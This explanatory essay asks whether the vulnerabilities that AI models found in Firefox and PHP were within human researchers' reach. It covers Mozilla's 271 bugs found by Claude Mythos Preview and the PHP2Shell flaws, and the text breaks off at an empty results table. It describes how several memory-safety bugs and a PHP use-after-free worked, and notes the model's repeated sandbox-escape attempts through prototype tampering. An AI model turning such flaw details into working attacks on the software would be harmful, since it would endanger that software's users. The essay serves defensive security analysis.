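# Whether the vulnerabilities AI finds are within human researchers' reach, and how to tell

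## What does it mean for a vulnerability to be within human reach?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking control of a computer. People have traditionally found vulnerabilities by reading code and by running automated tools, which produced many candidate findings for an expert to sort. Large language models now do a growing part of this work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published evidence, from Google's Big Sleep agent to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Big Sleep reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software in 2024. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. It restricted the model to selected partners.

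Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026 it published *The zero-days are numbered*, a post that the software blogger Willison (2026) credits to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. Holley announced that Firefox 150, released that week, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified. He also made two claims about how the model compares with people.

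Mozilla made two claims, one about coverage and one about human reach. It had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find that this model can't", and it had not seen "any bugs that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher".

The reach claim could be false while the coverage claim is true, or the reverse. A tool that found only simple flaws would never exceed human ability, but it would miss most of what experts find, so only the reach claim would be true of it. A stronger system might match experts on every kind of flaw and also find a few flaws that no expert could have found, which would make only the coverage claim true. The reach claim concerns individual bugs, so one clear counterexample would refute it. The coverage claim concerns kinds of flaw, so a single bug that people found and the model missed would not be enough to refute it. According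 to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), outside researchers reported 41 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026. Those 41 would refute the coverage claim only if they included a kind of flaw that the model cannot find.

Mozilla's argument that defenders can win depends on the coverage claim. An attacker can justify spending months of expert work on finding one bug, but not if defenders can cheaply find everything a human attacker could. The reach claim bears on a different worry, that only machines can find some flaws, so anyone without the best model would miss them. Holley doubts that future models will uncover such flaws, because people designed Firefox so that people could reason about it. His observation covers only what Mozilla had seen by April. In November, OpenAI said that its own model had found 81 more unknown vulnerabilities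 in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and records

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or a set of conditions that allows a breach of the product's security policy, so a bug with no effect on security does not count. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE record, has an identifier so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one.

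CVE records are a poor way to count flaws. CVE rules recommend a separate identifier for each flaw that a developer could fix independently, but Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff and tools into shared records. Three records for Firefox 150 cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, for a total of 316. This is more than the 271 from Mythos Preview because Mozilla's security team also finds bugs through fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.

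An exploit is a working procedure that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access, data or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take much more work. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process usually needs another flaw to get out of it, and must then defeat protections in the operating system. Mozilla rates a bug as serious when it causes certain kinds of crash, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. It generally doesn't build an exploit to check. It requires the model to produce something closer to what Lbath and colleagues call a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. This can be a working exploit or a test file that reliably crashes the program.

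### How experts find what fuzzers miss

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It suits memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access, because these often cause crashes that a machine can detect. It is poor at finding logic flaws, in which the program runs without error but allows something its designers meant to prevent. It also tests only the code that the generated inputs reach, and Mozilla acknowledges that some parts of Firefox are harder to fuzz than others.

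In code review, a person reads the source code, notices what each part assumes about the data it receives, and checks whether anything enforces that assumption. This is largely how elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers cannot, according to Mozilla, but the work is slow and few people can do it well.

A flaw in libwebp, Google's library for reading WebP images, illustrates the difference. Apple's security team reported it in September 2023, when attackers were already using it. The library reserves a block of memory of a precalculated size, then fills it with tables built from data in the image. A rare combination of tables makes the library write past the end of the block. Google had fuzzed this part of the library heavily for years without catching the flaw. In Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, the security researcher Ben Hawkes explains that a file must meet so many exact conditions to trigger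 it that one wrong bit makes the decoder reject the file harmlessly, so a fuzzer gets no sign that it was close. After fixing the flaw, Google released a new fuzzer aimed at the routines involved. Hawkes ran it for a while without finding the flaw.

Hawkes suspects that whoever discovered the flaw found it by reading the code. A reviewer would see the block of memory, wonder why nothing checked its limits, and keep digging until the reason for the missing check turned out to be subtly wrong. He adds that most reviewers would probably have given up. His account is an informed guess, since the discoverers have not come forward. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* is more optimistic about fuzzers, which it says usually find memory errors this complex, given enough time and conditions they can solve. Fuzzers also sometimes miss flaws because of poor preparation. Hawkes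 cites an earlier flaw in the font library FreeType that they missed only because nobody had set up the tests to use the library the way real programs did.

Language models let machines do something like code review. When Mozilla first had models such as GPT-4 read its code, they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Since then, both the models and the harness have changed. A harness is the software around a model that gives it code, tools and tests, and filters what it reports. Mozilla's harness points the model at a particular file, tells it that the code contains a bug, and has it write and run a test case. The harness then discards any suspected bug it cannot reproduce. Mozilla ran many such searches in parallel. So when Holley compares "this model" with human experts, he is comparing them with a model set up to run tests and read many files at once.

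### Three senses of reach

Holley's phrase "couldn't have been found" does not specify how much time and help the researcher gets. It has at least three possible readings, and each applies to exploiting a flaw as well as finding it.

| Sense of reach | Finding the flaw | Exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| In understanding | An expert can follow the flaw once someone explains it | An expert can follow a finished exploit and see why it works |
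| In principle | An expert could find it unaided, given enough time | An expert could build an exploit unaided, given enough time |
| In practice | An expert would find it within the time and money people actually spend | An expert would build an exploit within the time and money people actually spend |

"Unaided" here means without an AI model and without a hint about where to look. Ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers are allowed, since experts have always used them.

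A bug that nobody would ever have found may still be perfectly understandable once someone points it out. A reader made this point in the comments on *Firefox* (2026), the Linux news site LWN's notice of Holley's post. They were replying to another reader, who feared that if models began to find bugs beyond any top researcher, people would have to trust reports they could not understand. A flaw can go unnoticed because there is too much code to check, or because it depends on a coincidence between two distant components, and still take only five minutes to explain.

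The same exchange exposed a weakness in reach in principle. One reader wrote that a talented person with infinite patience could formally verify everything, that is, prove mathematically that each program meets its specification. By that standard nearly every flaw is within human reach, so the claim is almost empty. (A third reader objected that a proof that code meets its specification does not show that the specification matches what its developers wanted.) Reach in principle therefore needs a time limit. Mozilla's own post suggests one, since it describes attackers who put many months of human effort into a single bug. With that limit, the claim is that, for each of the 271 flaws, an elite researcher who worked on the right part of Firefox for some months could have found it. That is a substantial claim and could well be true.

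Reach in practice is a much stricter standard than reach in principle. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 271 Firefox flaws would have taken one expert six months to find. All of them would be reachable in principle, but finding them all would take about 135 years of work. A team of twenty would need almost seven years, and the code would keep changing in the meantime. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* similarly says that the bugs were not exotic, but that no human team could have found so many so fast.

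The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed time per flaw, though. At one week each, the total drops to about five years of work, which five people could finish in roughly one. Nobody has measured the real average. The time probably varies widely from bug to bug, and an expert who has spent months learning one component may then find several flaws there quickly. As a rough comparison, Mozilla shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025 from all sources, including fuzzers. At that pace, 271 fixes would take between nine and fourteen months. People and older tools could therefore have found a similar number of bugs in about a year, though not necessarily the same bugs, some of which had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

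Researchers may also be able to find a vulnerability without being able to exploit it. An expert might spot a memory error in an afternoon but never get an attack past the sandbox. Once a developer publishes a fix, anyone can read it to learn where the flaw was, but they would still have to build the exploit. Holley's claim about reach is about finding bugs, so it could be entirely correct even if a model can build exploits that human experts could not.

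### Whose reach

Holley's phrase "an elite human researcher" most naturally means that for every bug there is some researcher who could have found it. It could also make the stronger claim that a single researcher could have found every bug, but specialisation makes that very unlikely. *Rising From the Ashes (2026)* observes that successful attacks often require specialists in different fields to combine their work into long chains, whereas a single AI system can cover operating-system kernels, browsers, cryptographic protocols and web applications. A flaw that depends on two of these fields might escape each specialist working alone but be well within reach of the two working together.

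Whether a vulnerability is within reach depends on money as much as skill. Somebody found the WebP flaw in or before 2023, and Hawkes thinks it was probably the one that attackers used to install NSO Group's Pegasus spyware on a civil society worker's phone. If so, it was within practical reach of at least one organisation with a strong motive and a large budget. The library containing the flaw ships in most of the world's browsers, yet its fuzzers and reviewers had missed it. Whether the flaw counts as reachable therefore depends on who is looking. It was reachable in practice for the profession as a whole, including attackers, but a lone volunteer who maintains an image library might never have found it.

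For defenders, the useful standard is usually what a funded team could find, because a serious attacker can hire one. The reach of the whole profession matters for judging whether anyone would eventually have found the flaw.

### Why the claim is hard to check

Mozilla's reach claim is about what people would have found if the model had not found the flaws first. A direct test would have been to give experts the same code without the model's findings and wait to see which flaws they found. Mozilla describes no such test, and a clean one would be difficult to run on these 271 flaws now that the fixes are public.

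Mozilla offers the judgement of engineers with, in Holley's words, many years of experience in picking apart the work of the world's best security researchers. Their judgement is good evidence that the findings resemble human ones in kind and difficulty, but weaker evidence that a person would have found any particular bug. An engineer who opens one of these reports already has a test case that triggers the flaw and usually an explanation of the cause, so the reasoning from cause to crash may look short. The report leaves out the search, including the other places where the flaw might have been and the ideas that led nowhere.

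Hawkes's account of the WebP flaw is useful because he recorded his wrong turns. He knew which library was at fault and had the repair in front of him. Even so, he tried crafting inputs by hand, gave up, tried brute force, followed a mistaken theory about how the library's authors had calculated the memory sizes, and convinced himself that one promising route was impossible before he saw the answer. He needed about three full working days, and a great deal of help from another researcher, to understand a flaw that can be explained in a paragraph. Finding it without those clues would presumably have taken far longer, but we can't estimate how much longer from his three days.

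A similar confusion arose over whether smaller models could match Mythos Preview. Researchers at the security firm AISLE isolated a function in which Mythos had found a flaw, supplied some context about it, and asked eight models to assess it. One LWN reader objected that Mythos had found the flaw on its own. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* likewise points out that AISLE's result did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when searching a large codebase. If showing a small model the right function overstates its ability to find flaws, the same is true for a human reader.

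Findings also had to pass a filter before they reached Mozilla's engineers. A crash can pass through the harness before anyone understands it. A logic flaw too strange for a test to capture, or for a reader to accept, would probably have looked like a false alarm. Mozilla may not have encountered any such flaws, but the filter would have tended to remove them, so their absence from the 271 is weaker evidence than it appears.

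## What do maintainers see when they read the bugs that AI has found?

A maintainer is responsible for a software project and accepts or rejects the bug reports and fixes submitted to it. Firefox's maintainers have read several hundred reports of bugs that AI models found, and Mozilla has published twelve of them. Several Mozilla engineers also answered questions in *Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a thread that HieronymusBosch started on the forum Hacker News in May 2026. The published reports and the engineers' comments are the main public evidence for Holley's claim that an elite researcher could have found all of the bugs.

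### The Firefox findings

Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of bugs in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos Preview, had found them. According to The Next Web, a scan of nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files produced 112 separate reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 as security bugs and fixed them in Firefox 148. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

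Mozilla then built its own harness, tried it with Opus 4.6, and later switched it to Mythos Preview, which found the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150. The harness changed as well as the model, so the jump from 22 to 271 does not measure the difference between the two models. Mozilla credits both changes for its progress.

Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps. A low rating covers nuisances such as a harmless crash. None of the bugs was rated critical, which Mozilla uses for bugs that are as dangerous as high ones and are also already public or known to be used by attackers. Mozilla uses the ratings to decide how urgently to fix a bug. They don't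 measure how hard it was to find, so the 180 high ratings are not evidence of whether human researchers could have found those bugs.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, and the 271 were just under two-thirds of them.

| Source of the bug | Security bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's harness with other models | about 37 |
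| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | about 37 |
| Outside researchers | 41 |

The three approximate figures are each a third of 111, because Mozilla says only that those bugs split roughly evenly. Fuzzing, other internal techniques and outside researchers together account for about 78 fixes, well above the 20 to 30 a month from all sources in 2025. Mozilla says outside reports have risen significantly in recent months, and some of the researchers who sent them may have used AI models too.

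Because Mozilla groups its internal findings, its advisory for Firefox 150 lists far fewer CVE records than bugs. The Next Web counted 41, three of which are the group records that contain the 271. (The 41 records and the 41 outside reports are different counts that happen to match.)

### What made the bugs hard to find

Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. It released twelve early so that other developers could judge the findings themselves.

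One of the simplest bugs involves tables in web pages. A table cell can span several rows, and the page sets the number with an attribute called rowspan. The HTML standard, as quoted by a commenter on the bug tracker for WebKit (the engine of Apple's Safari browser), allows values up to 65,534. A value of zero makes the cell cover all the remaining rows in its group. Firefox stores the span in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535, so it caps the value written in the page. With a value of zero, however, the real span depends on the length of the table, which the cap did not limit, so a long enough table could overflow the field.

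The test file is extremely small, yet fuzzers missed the bug for years, probably because they seldom generated a page with both the special value and an enormous table. The limit had been publicly known since at least 2012, when an engineer noted on WebKit's tracker that Firefox capped rowspan because of a limitation in how it stored table cells. To find the bug, a reviewer who knew about the cap only had to ask whether any value could get around it.

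A 15-year-old bug in the legend element, which puts a caption on a group of form fields, was much more intricate. Mozilla says that triggering it took carefully coordinating edge cases in distant parts of the browser. These involved the limit on how deeply functions can call one another, the way scripts attach extra properties to objects on a page, and the way Firefox clears away groups of objects that refer to each other but that nothing else uses. Browser engineers understand each of these mechanisms, but someone who works on forms would have little reason to think about all of them at once.

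A similar bug affected the object element, which embeds one document in another. Mozilla's *Heap use-after-free in [@ nsObjectLoadingContent::UnloadObject] via missing script blocker on same-value* traces it to a combination of weaknesses. Firefox normally postpones a page's scripts during delicate operations, but one route through the code lacked that safeguard. Other code kept using an element without recording that it was in use. Firefox could therefore delete an element that it still needed. This is called a use-after-free bug, one of the most familiar kinds of memory-safety bug. The suggested fix mostly applied safeguards that Firefox already used elsewhere.

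The same report shows how a proof of vulnerability differs from an exploit. The test file made Firefox clear its memory at a predictable moment by calling a function that exists only in special testing versions of the browser. Mozilla still treated the bug as real, because the mistake does not depend on that function. The engineer requesting approval for the patch said it would not be very easy to build an exploit from it.

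Mozilla's *NaN-boxing type confusion in JSIPCValue deserialization* describes a bug in how Firefox's main process reads messages from a sandboxed process, which has far fewer privileges. Firefox's JavaScript engine stores each value in 64 bits. Many bit patterns mean "not a number", and the engine uses the spare ones to mark other kinds of value, such as the address of an object. Firefox therefore has to standardise any number from an untrusted process, or the engine may treat it as an address. The code that read these messages skipped that step. An attacker who had already taken over the sandboxed process might have used the bug to escape the sandbox.

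This flaw was only months old. It arrived with new message-handling code, which McCreight (2025) announced that December in *New serializer for child-to-parent JS actor messages* as part of work to make such messages safer. People had already attacked the same boundary. Mozilla's *[meta] Type checking for JS IPC messages* mentions two related exploits from the hacking contest Pwn2Own that used odd JavaScript values in messages. Firefox's older message code also handled these numbers correctly, so the knowledge needed to spot the mistake was available inside the project.

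A colleague who reviewed the repair called the bug "a great find", and McCreight, who had written the faulty code, agreed. McCreight later wrote on Hacker News that a human researcher could have found it, although it combined different areas of security nicely. This is the sample's most direct judgement of whether a human could have found a particular bug. McCreight had known about the engine's storage trick when writing the code, but had concentrated on the more complicated parts and had not considered what a plain number could do. Mozilla fixed the bug in Firefox 149, so it was apparently not one of the 271.

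One of the twelve reports is closer to a logic flaw. Firefox's main process would decode a wallpaper image sent by a sandboxed process, even if an attacker controlled that process. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw. Mozilla says that finding the problem took reasoning about which inputs the main process should trust, which is difficult to automate.

None of these five bugs depended on an idea new to security research. The legend and object bugs were hard because several known mechanisms had to interact. The rowspan and message bugs mostly required noticing a case that someone had overlooked. This supports Holley's claim if "could have been found" means within human researchers' reach in principle.

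It is weaker evidence of reach in practice, because finding the right combination of known mechanisms can be a huge task. If a browser had 1,000 mechanisms that might interact, there would be about 166 million ways to choose three of them. A good researcher rules out nearly all of these by reading the code and following suspicions, but could still spend years without looking at the three that matter. The legend bug survived for 15 years in a program whose source code anyone can read.

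### What the model tried and failed to do

Mozilla also read the logs of the model's failed searches and saw that it had tried many times to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes in the main process. Prototypes are templates from which JavaScript objects take shared properties, so changing one can affect every object that uses it. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox this way several times in recent years. Mozilla had responded by freezing these prototypes by default so that nobody could alter them, rather than fixing each escape route separately. The frozen prototypes stopped the model's attempts.

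The model tried a kind of attack that people had invented, and it was stopped by a defence that people had designed against human attackers. This fits the view that the model looks for much the same kinds of vulnerabilities as human experts do. It is weaker evidence that the defence is sound, because Mozilla did not say how many attempts there were or how long the model kept trying, and a stronger model might find a way past the frozen prototypes that this one missed.

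### How the engineers compare these bugs with others

In HieronymusBosch's thread, an engineer posting as IainIreland, who works on Firefox's JavaScript engine and fixed a number of the bugs, compared them with bugs found by fuzzing. Fuzzers often turn up a harmless-looking sequence of statements that happens to combine three corner cases. The bugs the model found seemed closer to what a human researcher would find by reading the code. IainIreland guessed that this was because the model starts from the code and looks for anything that could make one of the code's assumptions false. A fuzzer can try many more possibilities, but the model is better at choosing promising ones.

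IainIreland was most impressed by bugs in which Firefox checks a condition and acts on it later, and the test case cleverly changes the condition in between. Programmers have long known about these bugs, called time-of-check to time-of-use errors. Here too, the engineer admired how the model triggered a familiar type of flaw.

Another Firefox engineer, sfink, maintains a tool that scans Firefox's code for a particular mistake, in which the program keeps an object's address while the memory manager may move or delete the object. The tool did not cover one variant of the mistake, because sfink had thought it unlikely to cause real bugs and not worth the trouble. Then Claude began to report vulnerabilities of that variant. By sfink's account, Claude had found every important case by the time sfink had extended the tool and scanned all of Firefox. The tool found several more, but sfink does not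 know whether anyone could trigger them.

In this case a person knew about the pattern, had a tool that could look for it, and found more instances than the model once the tool covered it. The tool had not covered it earlier because of a decision about priorities, so these flaws are a clear example of bugs that people could in principle have found but had not. The comparison is also better than most because the tool searched the code independently instead of confirming bugs that someone had already pointed out. Still, it concerns only one kind of mistake, and Claude's reports prompted sfink to extend the tool.

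The engineers did not simply accept the model's explanations of the bugs. According to sfink, its analysis is usually "subtly wrong in important ways", and its suggested patches are at best a starting point. Experts who can correct the explanation evidently understand the bug, so there is little doubt that human experts can understand these bugs.

All of these judgements come from people working on one browser, and Mozilla's own harness had already filtered the reports they read by requiring a working test. Maintainers who receive unfiltered reports from strangers may see something quite different. Mozilla says that a few months earlier, AI-generated security reports to open-source projects were mostly known as unwanted "slop" that was plausible but wrong and took a lot of work to answer. Some projects refuse such reports altogether. In the same Hacker News thread, a user quoted the code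 of conduct of the programming language Zig, which bans the use of language models for writing issues (reports of problems in the software). Another user replied that the policy aims to develop human contributors, so the ban may not reflect the quality of the bugs.

### Objections to the count

Critics have disputed whether Mozilla's 271 items are vulnerabilities. One Hacker News user, jerrythegerbil, argued that a flaw counts as a vulnerability only once someone has substantial evidence that it affects security, such as a proof of concept. In this user's view, Mythos Preview had found 271 valid bugs, which was impressive enough without calling them vulnerabilities.

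The Firefox engineer mozdeco replied that well over 90 percent of the bugs came with a proof of concept, because the harness looks for crashes and needs a test case that causes one. People had found a smaller number by manual auditing, without such proof. Another Firefox engineer, IainIreland, conceded that the 271 bugs were "absolutely not" all exploitable, but said that Mozilla had counted security bugs the same way for years. Any inflation from that definition would therefore affect the old monthly figures too, so it would not explain the jump.

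That reply is a good defence of the trend, but it does not show how many of the 271 bugs an attacker could have used. When asked why Mozilla does not build exploits to check, mozdeco said the team would rather scan more code. Not knowing the number matters less for judging whether human researchers could have found the bugs than for judging how much danger Firefox was in.

The label "zero-day" caused a separate argument. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, endorsed Mozilla's view that the technology favours defenders, provided they can deliver patches to users quickly. A reader objected that most of the bugs were not zero-days. Whether they were depends on the definition. Some people use the term for any flaw the software's owner does not yet know about, which would cover all 271. Others reserve it for flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Mozilla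 evidently knew of no attacks using these bugs, since it rated none of them as critical.

Another of Schneier's readers looked through the notes for Firefox 150 and found only three bugs credited to Claude, one of them rated high. This doesn't contradict Mozilla's announcement, because the three are separate from the 271. Anthropic's security team had sent them to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla gave each one its own CVE record, as it does for outside reports. Mozilla counts the 271 as internal findings and lists them in the group records.

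A reader named Miguel Farah asked whether an ordinary code audit would have found a similar number of problems, and how many candidates the model had produced before filtering. On the number of candidates, sfink vaguely remembered an early raw count in the mid-thousands in HieronymusBosch's thread, and understood that none of the 271 had turned out to be false. The audit question bears directly on whether human researchers could have found these bugs, but nobody has run the audit that would settle it. Mozilla pays outsiders thousands of dollars for a security bug, so skilled people had a reason to look. They still left these bugs in place, which suggests that finding them was not worth the effort at that price. A large team paid to read the same files for months might have done much better.

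### How far to trust the engineers' verdict

Mozilla chose the twelve reports itself. It tried to cover a range of browser components, calls the selection "somewhat arbitrary", and hoped the reports would lend credence to its assessment of the model, so they are probably more impressive than the average finding. This bias may strengthen the case that the bugs are within human reach, because if the most intricate ones are, the plainer ones should be too. But the argument fails if some of the unpublished bugs are stranger than the twelve, and outsiders cannot rule that out from the sample.

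Mozilla is not a neutral judge either, because it worked with Anthropic and both organisations benefit if people believe the model makes Firefox safer. This is more reason to doubt the claim that the model matches the best human researchers than the claim that humans could have found its bugs, since the second claim does little to promote the model. But Mozilla also benefits from the second claim, which supports the reassuring conclusion that Firefox's flaws are finite and understandable. One Hacker News commenter had dismissed the April announcement as promotion for Anthropic, but after reading the technical post found it hard to deny that there was something real behind it. Outsiders can check the published bugs but can't easily repeat the search, and a reader on the forum Lobsters complained that Mozilla had not released its prompts.

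The engineers could see the finished bugs and also knew where each one came from. Mozilla has not reported a blind comparison, in which engineers would assess a mixture of bugs from people, fuzzers and models without knowing the source of each. Such a comparison could test whether the model's bugs resemble those of human researchers, but it would not show that a person starting from the source code would have found them. IainIreland had no direct access to Mythos Preview, took no part in prompting it, and judged only from the finished bugs.

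Finally, almost all of the bugs the engineers saw showed evidence of memory corruption, according to mozdeco. McCreight explained that memory errors are the easiest kind of result for the harness to confirm. A Hacker News user who examined the published reports noticed that every one led to C++ code, although C++ makes up only about a quarter of Firefox. Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors automatically, so a search for those errors will mostly find them in C++. The engineers' verdict is therefore well informed about memory-safety bugs in a browser, but they had far fewer logic flaws to judge.

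## Can AI exploit flaws that people could not?

Mozilla generally did not build exploits for the Firefox bugs, so they are better evidence about finding flaws than about exploiting them. The strongest candidate for an exploit beyond human ability comes from PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two critical vulnerabilities, now known as PHP2Shell. Its developers had noticed the weakness behind one of them in 2024 but knew of no way to attack it. Researchers using AI models had a working attack in August 2026, about two weeks after they started.

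### The two PHP flaws

Both flaws appear when a visitor's request to a website fails badly partway through, for example because it runs out of memory. In the first flaw, the failure leaves some data half prepared, and PHP's clean-up code may treat it as complete. In the second, PHP keeps a record of one request's data after releasing the memory that held it, and a later request may use the outdated record. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) carries the official advisory.

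Neither of the flaws behind PHP2Shell is of a new kind. The second resembles the use-after-free bug in Firefox's object element. Thai Duong, chief executive of the security firm Calif, told the Wall Street Journal that people had flagged this class of bug decades earlier and dismissed it as too hard to exploit, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Any claim that PHP2Shell was beyond human researchers therefore depends mainly on how hard the flaws were to exploit.

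### Who found them, and when

Press accounts give credit differently. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* names only Wiz, a Google-owned security company. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* credits Ryan Austin of Calif with both flaws. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dates resolve most of this. *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, draws on the PHP project's own account, and *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*, from the Spanish news site Okdiario, reports the timelines that Calif and Wiz published.

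| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices signs of the first weakness while repairing problems from an outside audit |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins auditing PHP with OpenAI's models |
| 1 August | Austin finds several routes of attack |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 14 August | Calif sends a demonstration attack, and PHP confirms the next day that it works |
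| 19 August | Wiz finds its first PHP flaw |
| 21 August | Calif sends a second report |
| 24 August | Wiz reports to PHP |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further route of attack |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day early because details had leaked |

Calif was working under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives researchers access to its models so they can look for flaws in open-source software. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* dates Austin's discovery to 11 August, but according to Calif's timeline that was the day the firm reported it.

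A PHP developer noticed the first flaw, and Calif was the first to show that an attacker could use it. OpenAI had traced the same cause by the day Calif reported it, and Wiz found both flaws independently later that month. Credit for the second flaw is less clear. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) credits Calif with one flaw and Wiz with both, while Okdiario credits the two firms with the two flaws. Calif's second report reached PHP three days before Wiz's first. The second flaw matters here because @IT links the warning signs of 2024 only to the first.

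### Two years without an exploit

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI says developers and security teams examined the code but could not fully resolve the problem, and researchers using AI then found practical ways to exploit it within two weeks. This account makes the two years sound like a long human attempt that failed.

The PHP project gives a different account. According to @IT, nobody had confirmed a way to attack the flaw in 2024, so the developers prioritised problems that were clearly dangerous. Each proposed fix also had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, exposing servers to attacks that knock them offline, or forcing outside developers to change their PHP extensions. The project wanted consensus but could not choose between the options, and has since called the delay an organisational failure. Tom's Hardware reports that the project had one full-time employee and 14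 part-time contractors. The Week's *PHP* quotes the Guardian's summary that the problem was "too expensive and too tricky to fix".

The developers were deciding whether and how to repair a weakness. None of these accounts describes an expert who spent weeks trying to exploit it and gave up. Calif's researchers set out to attack PHP, a different task that could have led to a different answer even without AI. Their exploit proves that the 2024 judgement was mistaken, but not that a determined human exploit writer would have made the same mistake.

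The outside audit of 2024 is a closer comparison, since professionals were looking for flaws. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says that the security company Quarkslab reported several vulnerabilities and praised the overall quality of PHP's code. The weakness behind PHP2Shell was found only afterwards, during the repairs. Two years later, Calif's researchers, working with AI, found routes of attack within two days. The contrast favours the AI-assisted team, but the two audits may have differed in scope and budget. Calif may also have known about the weakness already. The PHP Foundation had asked for the new audit, and if it passed on what its developers had seen in 2024, Austin started with a valuable hint.

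### Could a human attacker have used them?

Wiz makes the boldest claims. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Protos reports that one of Wiz's founders said people would probably never have found PHP2Shell.

A PHP developer spotted signs of the first flaw in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the founder's claim. The claim could still be true of the second flaw.

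Tzadik's claim is about exploitation, and there is a reasonable case for it. Almost every version since PHP 5.4 contains at least one of the flaws, so attackers had more than ten years to exploit them and a strong incentive to do so. Brokers pay up to $500,000 for a way to take over WordPress, a single program written in PHP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. A method that worked on much of the web should have been worth far more. Yet the earliest attempts Amazon detected came on 17 October 2026, four days before the fixes.

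That argument has two weaknesses. An attacker with such a valuable method would have used it sparingly and told nobody, so a lack of known attacks doesn't mean there were none. The flaws were also less convenient to exploit than their reach suggests. Tom's Hardware notes that an attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, and Hacktron says the attacker has to adapt the attack to each target. A skilled attacker might have judged that easier ways into a website were a better use of several months.

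Wiz's own description of the work also counts against a literal reading of Tzadik's remark. Okdiario reports that, according to the company, a single researcher using these models finished in a week what would have taken a large team months. If a large team could have done it in months, people could have exploited the flaws. Mint similarly reports that the models helped Wiz's researchers study the failures, refine the attack and test the patches, which would otherwise have taken a lot of manual testing and expert effort. On this evidence, Tzadik's remark describes what human attackers would have found worthwhile and isn't good evidence of what they could do.

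Calif gives people more of the credit. Its researchers used both AI tools and human expertise to build their exploits, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a WIRED report. Austin said he used no models or tools that others could not obtain, and he cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

He and his colleagues knew PHP unusually well. That May, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) had described an AI-assisted exploit for a different PHP flaw. The same post announced that Calif had hired Stefan Esser, whom it called "the PHP security guy" of twenty years earlier. If Austin is right, experts and models produced the PHP exploits together, so the result doesn't show whether either would have succeeded alone.

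Both firms have something to gain from their version. Wiz belongs to Google, and it credited Google's model Gemini 4 Argon in particular. Calif pairs models with human experts, so it benefits if customers believe the experts are necessary.

Another team's experience suggests that finding the flaw took less expertise than Austin's caution implies. *The Hackening*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software. On the Friday before the release, one of the original researchers told Lorenc's team only that something was coming in PHP. That night the team used its own harness, a frontier model and the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP" to find the same flaw.

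Lorenc's team already knew that PHP contained something serious, which gave them a reason to keep searching, and their harness may have helped the model in ways that aren't apparent from the short prompt. They also had several findings, and learned which of them matched the original report only after a full briefing the next day. Still, the model didn't need a PHP specialist to point it to the right part of the code. Lorenc describes finding the issue, not building an exploit, so his account doesn't address Tzadik's claim about exploitation.

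Hacktron's experiment is more relevant to exploitation. A researcher there gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked each to adapt it to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
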